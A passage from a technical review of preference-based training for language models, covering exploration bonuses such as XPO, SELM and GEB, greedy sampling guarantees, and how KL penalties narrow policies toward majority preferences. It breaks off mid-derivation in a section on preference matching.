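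The maze results are weaker. QDHF scored 42.0, close to the 42.7 of the search with the true measure, but the best method without human feedback reached 40.0. These scores count every solution found during the search. For only the solutions left in the final archive, QDHF scored 22.5 and the version with early judgements scored 23.7. The learned axes led the search to many different solutions, but the archive did not keep all of them.

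A program that knew the true measure made the judgements in both robot tasks. For images, Ding and colleagues varied the random input to the image generator Stable Diffusion and used 10,000 judgements from a network trained on human ratings of similarity. They then asked people to compare the results for 100 simple prompts. People preferred QDHF's set of images in 58% of answers and the best-scoring images from ordinary sampling in 32%. They picked QDHF's set as more varied in 67% of answers and the other set in 25%. Both methods generated the same number of images, so QDHF's advantage did not come from generating more.

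QDHF learns to measure how different solutions are, but not how good they are. The arm task scores solutions by a formula for the joint angles, and the image task uses a network's estimate of how well the picture fits the prompt. Using QDHF for PbRL would require replacing these scores with a learned reward and rescoring the whole archive whenever new answers change that reward. People would have to answer questions about both similarity and preference.

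*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a closely related method, DivHF. People judge which two of three solutions are most alike and which two differ most, so each triple yields more information. DivHF did better than QDHF on a set of simulated control tasks, but the paper describes the work as preliminary and leaves open how to handle people who disagree about what counts as different.

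### The cost of several policies

Comparisons between these methods usually hold the number of answers fixed, but not the amount of experience. In the algorithm as Driss and colleagues write it, all three agents act at every step, so a walking run of 500,000 steps yields 1.5 million recorded steps, with three policies to train. This extra experience might explain some of PB²'s lead over QPA, but not all of it, because TS also had three agents and did no better than QPA on the walking tasks. Extra experience is easy to generate in a simulator. But DPS was designed for cases such as clinical trials and work with people, where running a policy is as demanding as asking about it, and tripling the number of runs would be a serious burden.

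MAP-Elites needs far more simulation steps. The QDHF maze experiment tested 200 new policies in each of 1,000 rounds, with 250 steps per test, for a total of 50 million steps to train a small simulated robot. Its control networks had a single hidden layer of eight units, and random changes to a network with millions of parameters would be much less likely to produce a useful policy.

The agents also have to share a limited number of queries to the teacher. Ten queries contain 20 segments, or about seven per agent in a population of three and four in a population of five. On the two-legged walker, Driss and colleagues got the best results with three or four agents. A population of two started well but fell behind, and adding a fifth agent brought no significant gain. *One Solution is Not All You Need* leaves open how many policies a task requires. In the maze, PB² came last after eight queries.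 Its five runs all did about equally badly, so the cause may be that so few answers were spread over three agents.

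## Deciding whether a language model needs an exploration bonus

Training several large language models at once is expensive, so developers usually train one, sample two responses to each prompt from it and ask which is better. In this method, called greedy sampling, the model is always the best policy under the current reward estimate, and exploration comes only from the randomness of its output. An exploration bonus is a term added to the training loss that is meant to make the model try responses it seldom gives. It is a cheaper way to widen the search than training more models. Some theorists have proved that greedy sampling is efficient without a bonus, and others that it can need an exponential number of samples. These results are compatible because the number of samples needed depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty, and on the range of the rewards.

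### Why greedy sampling can be efficient

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analysed a simple loop. In each round the program draws a prompt, samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and records which the judge prefers. It then fits the reward to all the answers so far, and the next policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for that estimate. The regret after $T$ rounds is

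$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big],$$

where $J$ is the KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest $J$. Regret therefore measures the distance to the best penalised policy, which itself stays fairly close to the reference policy.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, there are problems on which the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. Wu and colleagues proved that with the penalty, greedy sampling has a regret of at most order

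$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta).$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $d$ measures how often a model that fits all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one.

The proof starts from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that factor lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does the rescaling term. Every policy that could be optimal therefore satisfies

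$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

With β at 1, every candidate policy gives each response between 0.37 and 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does. Samples from the reference policy therefore contain evidence about everything the best policy might do, so no separate search is necessary.

The penalty also reduces the loss from errors in the estimated rewards. A small error shifts the penalised policy only slightly, and a slight shift does little harm because the objective is nearly flat near its optimum. Wu and colleagues bound the loss by the average squared error of the estimate divided by β. The squared error falls roughly as $1/t$, and the $1/t$ terms add up to 9.8 over 10,000 rounds. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy completely to the wrong response. The loss is then proportional to the error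 itself, which falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the $1/\sqrt{t}$ terms add up to about 199 over the same rounds.

The theorem extends to preferences that no reward function can describe, such as cyclic ones. The target is then a policy that no other policy beats on average when the KL penalty applies to both. Earlier guarantees for this case were of order $\sqrt{T}$ and relied on optimism.

In simulations with six possible actions and β set to 1, greedy sampling learned about as fast as methods that use optimistic estimates, though its total regret was slightly higher. With only six actions, a policy will soon try a good one, so these simulations do not show what happens when the best response is rare.

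### Learning only which response is best

A developer may care less about a policy's exact probabilities than about whether the reward model ranks the best response first. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, therefore defines regret differently, as the reward lost by giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the truly best one. Under certain conditions, greedy sampling's total regret under this definition never exceeds a fixed limit, however long training continues. The same holds for DPO when it trains on newly collected comparisons.

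The most important condition is that, for every prompt, the best response beats every other by at least a fixed margin of reward. Once all the estimated rewards are accurate to within less than half this margin, the top-ranked response is correct and the loss is zero. The probability of a larger error shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected losses add up to a finite total. With a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the reference policy, reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas Wu and colleagues' guarantee for recovering the whole penalised policy requires a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

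Kang tested this on a simulated problem with six actions and β set to 1, ½ and ⅓. The one-step loss was close to zero well before round 100 of 200. Kang chose a problem with a clear margin, using a program that rejected 46 others before finding one whose best action beat the second best by at least 0.2 in each of 20,000 contexts.

The theorem does not apply when the margin is zero, which is the case for many ordinary prompts, such as those with two equally good answers or one good answer in two equally good wordings. Kang describes the margin as a condition on candidate responses that users can tell apart, but the proof still requires a unique best response. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about whether training would keep several good behaviours.

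It also gives the reward model credit for a response that the policy may almost never produce. Ranking every possible text is infeasible, so in practice a program would sample some responses and pick the one with the highest estimated reward. If the best response appears once in a million samples, a set of 16 has a 0.0016% chance of including it.

### Rare responses and the limit set by the reference policy

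Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good one with probability $p$. A policy that stays at the reference because it has not found this response loses about

$$\beta \log\!\big(1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big)$$

per round under the penalised objective. The table shows what this means when $p$ is one in a million.

| β | Largest possible increase in probability | Good response's share under the best policy | Loss per round while it is unknown |
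|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.0003% | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% | 0.31 |

Greedy sampling with two responses per round needs about 500,000 rounds on average to see the good response, whatever the value of β. By then the total regret is about 1 with β at 1, about 1,100 with β at 0.1 and about 155,000 with β at 0.05. These figures assume that the reward model rates the unseen response no differently from the others. The theorem looks favourable with a large β partly because the objective barely penalises failing to find a rare response.

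When β is small, the best policy may depend on responses that greedy sampling very rarely produces. With β at 0.05, the best policy could give 83% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of one in 100 million, but greedy sampling would take 50 million rounds on average to produce it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a bonus called XPO, showed that the number of samples greedy sampling needs can be exponential in $1/\beta$.

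The guarantees for greedy sampling contain the same exponential. Wu and colleagues' regret bound includes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and they leave open whether a better proof could remove it. The example suggests that no proof can remove it entirely for greedy sampling, because the regret before discovery grows almost as fast as $e^{1/\beta}$ if the response is rare enough. At the same β, Wu and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons requires 79 billion comparisons multiplied by terms for coverage, accuracy and the number of candidate rewards. Kang's bound on total regret is finite, but for two-way comparisons it includes a factor of at least $10^{17}$ at this β, even if the rewards span a range of only 1.

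Assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 is also optimistic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best response would then beat the worst only 73% of the time, whereas nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to nonsense. A 99% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6. For rewards with range $R$, the factor becomes $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about $10^{20}$ when $R = 4.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With a factor this large, the theorem gives no useful assurance that greedy sampling works, although it may still work.

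A bonus can shorten the search in the example. With β at 0.1, if the reward model rated the unseen good response at 1, the policy would give it in 2.2% of samples and find it after about 46. But the reward model would have to single that response out. If it optimistically rated every unseen response at 1, and these made up half of the reference policy's output, the good response's probability would rise only from one to two in a million. Optimism works when the reward model can recognise a promising kind of response, for example because answers about some responses help it predict the ratings of others.

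No bonus can make the penalised policy produce a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the tighter limit. A developer who needs a response beyond that limit can lower β, fine-tune the reference policy on examples of such responses, or replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. With β at 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, three such rounds can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $10^{13}$. If the reward estimates stay the same, the three rounds lead to the same policy as one round with β at 0.033, so they also concentrate the policy more than one round at 0.1 would.

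### The problem with weak opponents

Greedy sampling can also fail to learn from good responses it has already found. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the Bradley–Terry curve, which is nearly flat when one response is much better than the other.

Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and the program compares each with a weak response whose reward is 0. The good responses win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 4,100 comparisons. If the program compares the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. Using the weak response therefore requires roughly 280 times as many comparisons, and this ratio grows exponentially with the reward gap between the weak response and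 the good ones.

Chen and colleagues express the same relation in terms of errors. Near a reward difference of $\Delta$, an error in the predicted win rate corresponds to an error in the reward of about

$$\frac{\text{error in win rate}}{\sigma'(\Delta)}, \qquad \sigma'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The slope $\sigma'(\Delta)$ is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and 0.0025 when they differ by 6, so an error of one percentage point can hide a reward error of about 4. This is why earlier guarantees, with or without a bonus, grew exponentially with the reward range. Wu and colleagues draw one response in every pair from the reference policy, which is often a weak opponent. Their bound avoids the problem because it assumes a reward range of 1, so no response can win more than 73% of the time.

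Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, gradually strengthens the opponent. It draws the second response in each comparison from a fixed policy, trains a new policy against it, and then uses the new policy as the next opponent. In the example, suppose training stops each time the policy wins 90% of comparisons with its current opponent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. The opponent's reward rises from 0 to 2.2 and then to 4.4, and the gap between the win rates of the two good responses widens from 0.4 percentage points to 3.5 and then to 18.6.

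SE-POPO also adds a bonus when fitting the reward. Earlier bonuses favoured reward estimates under which some policy could earn a high reward, but this one favours estimates under which the new policy would often beat its opponent. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so once a response is predicted to win almost every time, raising its estimated reward further barely increases the bonus.

The number of samples required for an error of ε is then at most of order $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic terms, where $d$ is the number of features that determine preferences. This is polynomial in the reward range $R$, but $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 21, so the practical advantage depends on the constants in the polynomial and exponential bounds. The theorem also assumes that preferences are linear in known features and that β shrinks as training gets longer. It measures the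 loss in reward alone, whereas Wu and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so the two guarantees are for different objectives.

An experiment with Llama-3-8B suggests that the choice of opponent matters. Chen and colleagues used DPO without a bonus and either sampled both responses from the latest policy or took one from the starting model. After the third round, the policy trained on its own pairs won 91.2% of comparisons with the starting model, and the other won 89.4%. They also report that the first policy's average reward was much higher. Their table shows the opposite for the third round, but the main results give the higher figure for ordinary DPO, which samples both responses from the latest policy, so the two entries are probably swapped. Common online training already samples this way and so avoids the weakest opponents without a bonus.

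### How the bonuses in XPO, VPO and SELM work

XPO appeared in the same year as two similar methods, VPO from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* and SELM from *Self-Exploring Language Models*. All three avoid estimating uncertainty directly, for example with several reward models, because this is costly for a large language model. They add one term to the DPO loss instead. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, give the version used in XPO and SELM as

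$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises this loss, so it lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically gives. The probability has to go elsewhere, and some of it may reach better responses. VPO does something similar with the responses that lost their comparisons, and uses the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of π. The version of SE-POPO that Chen and colleagues ran penalises this ratio too, for responses from the current opponent.

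The theoretical motivation for VPO and SELM starts from a different expression. When the program fits the reward, it prefers estimates under which the best penalised policy would do well:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \Big[L_{\text{BT}}(r) - \kappa \max_\pi J(\pi, r)\Big].$$

Li and colleagues proved that under a KL penalty the second term has no effect on the resulting policies. The term looks optimistic because raising the reward of a little-known response increases it without contradicting the preference answers collected so far.

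### When the bonus cancels out

The proof takes two steps. First, the highest value of the penalised objective is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Second, the reward in DPO has the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the expectation becomes the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the reference policy. That average is the sum of all the probabilities in $\pi$, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, so the bonus is zero for every policy and training is identical to ordinary DPO.

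The original bonus depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. DPO's formula fixes that point in a way that removes the bonus exactly.

A different zero point gives a different result, and this is how the methods in actual use escape the proof. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses. What remains of the bonus can be rewritten as

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

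which is not constant. VPO instead assumes that the average reward is zero under a separate distribution of responses, which it approximates with rejected responses. XPO has its own derivation, which depends on the logarithm in the KL penalty. Li and colleagues accept that the losses these methods actually train on remain effective. Their theorem therefore shows a gap between the motivation and the implementation, and does not show that XPO, VPO and SELM are merely DPO under another name.

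The rewritten form also shows that SELM's bonus rewards the policy for moving away from the reference policy in any direction. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good answers half the time and β is 1. The bonus is 0 for a policy that keeps the even split and 0.83 for one that gives one of the answers 95% of the time, whichever it is. Comparisons between the answers would pull the policy back towards the even split, but the bonus alone is higher for the narrower policy.

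### A bonus that depends on rarity

Li and colleagues propose a general exploratory bonus (GEB) that is meant to favour rare responses reliably. Under their condition for optimism, if the current policy gives two responses equally often, the bonus must more strongly raise the probability of the one that the reference policy gives less often. The reference policy stands in for what earlier rounds have sampled, so responses that are rare under it count as little explored.

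GEB meets this condition by making the reward inside the bonus also depend on the reference probabilities, which offsets the pull of the KL penalty. After simplification, the three versions tested under a KL penalty are averages over the reference policy's responses of $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. All three increase when a response becomes less likely under the policy. The framework also covers penalties other than KL. Under some of these, the original bonus discourages exploration by pulling the policy back towards the reference.

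To see how the versions differ, suppose the reference policy gives three responses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the current policy is still identical to it. The table shows how each bonus changes when one percentage point of probability moves between the most common response and the rarest.

| Bonus, averaged over the reference policy | From common to rare | From rare to common |
|---|---|---|
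| $-\log \pi$ (XPO and SELM) | +0.0006 | +0.0006 |
| $-\pi$ (GEB) | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ (GEB) | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| $1/\pi$ (GEB) | −0.074 | +0.095 |

Two of GEB's versions favour the rare response, as intended. The version with $1/\pi$ meets the condition but favours the common response at the start of training. The condition compares responses that the current policy gives equally often, but at the start, the response that is rare under the reference policy is also rare under the current one.

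In their experiments, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones. With this change, all three versions produced more responses than DPO that were unlikely under the reference policy. But people's preferences about an unlikely response may already be known. Even after a thousand comparisons have shown that such a response is bad, the formula treats it the same as an unlikely response that nobody has seen. Only the comparison part of the loss can keep the policy away from the bad response.

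### Tests on chat models

Both groups trained models for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with a reward model in place of human judges. The table gives win rates on held-out prompts, judged by the same reward model as in training.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 72.4% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
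| XPO | 73.0% | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| VPO | – | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| SELM | – | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | – | – |
| GEB, three versions | – | 74.3–75.0% | 79.7–81.0% |

Most of these differences are too small to support a ranking. XPO was slightly better than DPO in Chen and colleagues' test and slightly worse in Li and colleagues' test, although both tests started from the same kind of Llama model and used the same source of prompts, with different reward models as judges. SELM beat DPO on Llama and lost to it on Mistral. GEB matched or exceeded every other method in its two columns, but it led DPO by less than three points, and the researchers who proposed GEB ran the comparison.

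The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers and the score corrects for their length. DPO scored 36.1, XPO 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. Chen and colleagues give such benchmarks little weight, because the judge differs from the one that supplied the training preferences. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues' three versions of GEB scored between 24.9 and 28.3 on Llama. One version scored lower than DPO, which has no bonus and scored 25.7.

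SE-POPO and XPO also produced slightly longer responses than DPO. Chen and colleagues explain that the bonuses in both methods reward the model for assigning low probability to the sampled responses, which encourages it to write longer ones. They believe the full form of SE-POPO's bonus would reduce this effect, but it requires fresh samples throughout training and was too slow to run.

There is little sign that a bonus made the chat models more varied. Li and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences in the responses sampled in the last round. For two-word sequences, the share was 27.0% with DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% with GEB. The share reflects differences in wording, so it can't show whether the models found answers with new meanings.

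### Where a bonus is most likely to help

Whether greedy sampling is enough depends on how rare the better responses are, how many samples training will draw and how much probability the penalised optimum would give those responses. A developer can estimate how rare the better responses are by drawing many samples from the reference policy for each of a few hundred prompts.

Suppose training lasts three rounds and samples two responses to each of 20,000 prompts per round, or 120,000 responses in total. If the reference policy uses a better style of answer once in a thousand responses, the style will appear about 120 times. Greedy sampling should be enough to find it, provided that the reward model scores the style higher across prompts. If the style appears once in a million responses, the chance of seeing it at all is 11%. With a reward advantage of 1 and β at 0.1, the best policy would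 use this rarer style for only about 2% of its answers, so a bonus would gain little. With an advantage of 3, the best policy would use it almost always, and a bonus that made the style more frequent could help a lot.

The maths experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to this last case. They started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left 12,000. They then trained the model with DPO or GEB on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, as judged by a program. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

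| Test | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

The gain on OlympiadBench is larger than any gain in the chat experiments. The AIME result is weaker evidence, because that competition has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them. Both results may not carry over to ordinary preferences, because a program that checks answers makes fewer mistakes than people who compare essays.

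If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, the problem yields no training pair and the model can't learn from it. An exploration bonus can help with such a problem only if what the model learns from other problems eventually leads it to a correct answer. Otherwise, the developer has to supply a worked solution or start from a stronger reference policy.

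## Setting an objective whose best policy is not narrow

Even a perfect search ends in a narrow policy if the objective's best policy is narrow. How narrow it is depends on β, the rewards and the reference policy.

### How a 60% majority takes 98% of the responses

In the earlier 60–40 example, the reference policy gives two responses, A and B, equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. The reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the odds of A against B under the best penalised policy are

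$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log 1.5}{\beta}\Big) = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

| β | A's share | B appears once in about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 2.2 samples |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 samples |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 3.3 samples |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 59 samples |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 3,300 samples |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 4 × 10¹⁷ samples |

The policy reproduces people's preferences only when β is 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share $p$ of people prefers a response, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent $1/\beta$ is between 10 and 100. With an 80–20 split and β at 0.1, the minority's response appears about once in a million samples.

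The same happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes. If the reference policy gives the four answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy outputs "a higher minimum wage" 99.996% of the time.

They also argue that the effect removes harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms. How much it removes depends on how evenly preferences divide and on β. With a 52–48 split, the slightly preferred word gets 69% of the probability when β is 0.1 and 99.97% when β is 0.01.

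### When the reference policy outweighs the majority

The formula can also distort preferences in the opposite direction. If the reference policy gives A, the majority's choice, only 1% of the time, the odds of A at β = 1 are 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises A to 37%, and 0.05 raises it to 97%. A β of about 0.081 would give 60%, but for the earlier prompt, where the reference policy was evenly split, the same β gives A 99.3%. Developers normally use one β for all prompts, so they cannot get 60% on both.

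*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of a minority's preferences. In the paper's extreme case, the reference policy gives one of two responses almost all of the probability, and the trained policy does much the same, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. As the 1% example shows, the lost preference can even be the majority's.

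Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided pairs were common when they sampled two responses to each prompt from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy's relative probability for one of the two responses was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predictions were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each additional word has a probability of one half, ten more words make a response about 1,000 times less likely.

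Some later papers use "preference collapse" for what happens without a KL penalty. A policy that maximises reward alone always gives the response with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. A KL penalty reduces this effect but introduces the reference policy's bias, which was the original concern.

### Why perfect training can aim at a narrow policy

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) makes a broader argument about the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly. The same formula gives that policy's odds, which are the reference odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$.

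With a weak penalty, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the best policy.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. In mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. If one correct answer was 99 times as likely as another under the reference policy, it therefore still is after training. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio between the correct ones.

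When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. In one simulation, a response with a reward of 0.75 had a reference probability of 1.7%, and a response with a reward of 1 had a reference probability of 0.26%. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at a β of about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the lower-reward response at a β of 0.15 and the higher-reward response at 0.10.

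The phrase "designed to mode collapse" is stronger than what the formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves show that the best policy can cover several good responses if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward and the reference policy does not strongly favour one of them. They claim that common settings do not meet these conditions.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering penalties

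A common explanation for narrow policies is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. The forward KL divergence averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's responses. When fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse divergence places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both. People therefore call the reverse divergence "mode-seeking" and the forward divergence "mode-covering".

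GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this contrast does not determine whether a policy becomes narrow. First, a language model, unlike a bell curve, can represent a distribution with many peaks, so minimising either divergence to a given target leads to that target. Second, the penalty measures the distance to the reference policy, whereas training moves the policy towards $\pi^*$, which also depends on the reward. If $\pi^*$ has one peak, a policy that matches it perfectly has one peak too.

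Using a forward penalty changes $\pi^*$ but does not guarantee variety. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. For the 60–40 prompt with an even reference policy, the two penalties give A the following shares.

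| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 98.8% |

The direction of the penalty affects how quickly B's share shrinks as β falls. The share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty. Even the forward penalty does not preserve the 60–40 split at the usual values of β. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the reference policy's bias.

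### Possible responses and likely responses

Other theorists conclude that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, the best penalised policy is unique and also gives every response a positive probability. The paper concludes that the policy cannot become deterministic or reduce any response's probability to zero.

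This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, because a positive probability can be extremely small. In the 80–20 example, B keeps a probability of about one in a million, which satisfies the theorem even though hardly any user would see B. Even with the 60–40 split and β at 0.1, the effective number of responses is only 1.09 out of a possible 2. Anyone who wants a varied policy should therefore set a minimum for this number or for each response's share.

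### A larger β

Raising β is the simplest remedy, since it needs no new algorithm. For the 60–40 prompt with an even reference policy, β = 1 restores the correct shares. But a higher β also weakens training where people agree. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and 99% of people prefer the good one. With β at 0.1, the bad response almost disappears. With β at 1, it still makes up 8% of the output. GX-Chen and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation, where a stronger penalty spread the policy over more of the good actions but also left more probability on bad ones.

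The image experiment by Tan and colleagues, described earlier, shows a similar tradeoff with rewards learned from human preferences. Adding a KL penalty recovered about a third of the variety lost in training, as measured by the DINO-based Vendi score, but lost more than half of the gain in predicted preference. A larger β also pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's biases, which worsens the problem in the 1% example.

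### Separate weights for entropy and the reference policy

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms. One is the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high when the new policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The other is the new policy's own entropy $H(\pi)$, which the objective rewards. The usual penalty gives both terms the weight β. Their method, soft preference learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own weight α:

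$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\,\exp(r/\alpha).$$

A larger α makes the policy concentrate less on high rewards, and the ratio β/α determines how much the reference policy influences the result. For the 60–40 prompt with an even reference policy and β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces A's share from 98% to 88%, and raising it to 1 reduces the share to 60%. Slocum and colleagues also give a DPO version of the method.

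The ratio α/β acts like the temperature setting that makes a language model's output more varied. Temperature flattens the probabilities of each word separately, so a long response can soon include a word that makes no sense. SPL instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses while keeping their order, so the best response under the objective stays the most likely. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. With α at twice β, the SPL model varied the names and relationships and still wrote readable stories.

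In their main chat test, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference comparisons, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine combinations, and beat every other sampling method they tried on six. But programs calculated all the scores, so the result does not show that people noticed or liked the extra variety.

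The problem-solving experiments used UltraFeedback for training and mathematics problems with checkable answers for testing. As in the 60–40 example, if 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% another, a policy with β = 0.1 uses the second technique in only 1.7% of its attempts. Sixteen attempts would then have a 24% chance of including the second technique at least once, which is a serious problem if only that technique works.

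On the hardest school-level problems, SPL's success rate after 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, DPO did best. The more varied models were also less likely to succeed on their first attempt, so the method suits users who can check many answers.

In a third test, on multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probability a model assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been before preference training. SPL reduced overconfidence below its original level, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

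Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality fell when α was higher. They suggest that noise in the comparisons is one reason. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and much of this may be random error. Suppose 60% of votes favor A and 40% favor B. A policy that chooses A 98% of the time corrects the votes for B if they are random errors, as a majority vote would, but ignores a large minority if they are sincere preferences. The 60–40 split alone does not show which they are.

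### Preference matching

SPL still depends on the reference policy, even with α at 1. Xiao and colleagues wanted a policy that matches the reward model's preferences exactly, so that

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

They looked for a term $R(\pi)$ that produces this policy when added to the reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at the desired policy gives the differential equation

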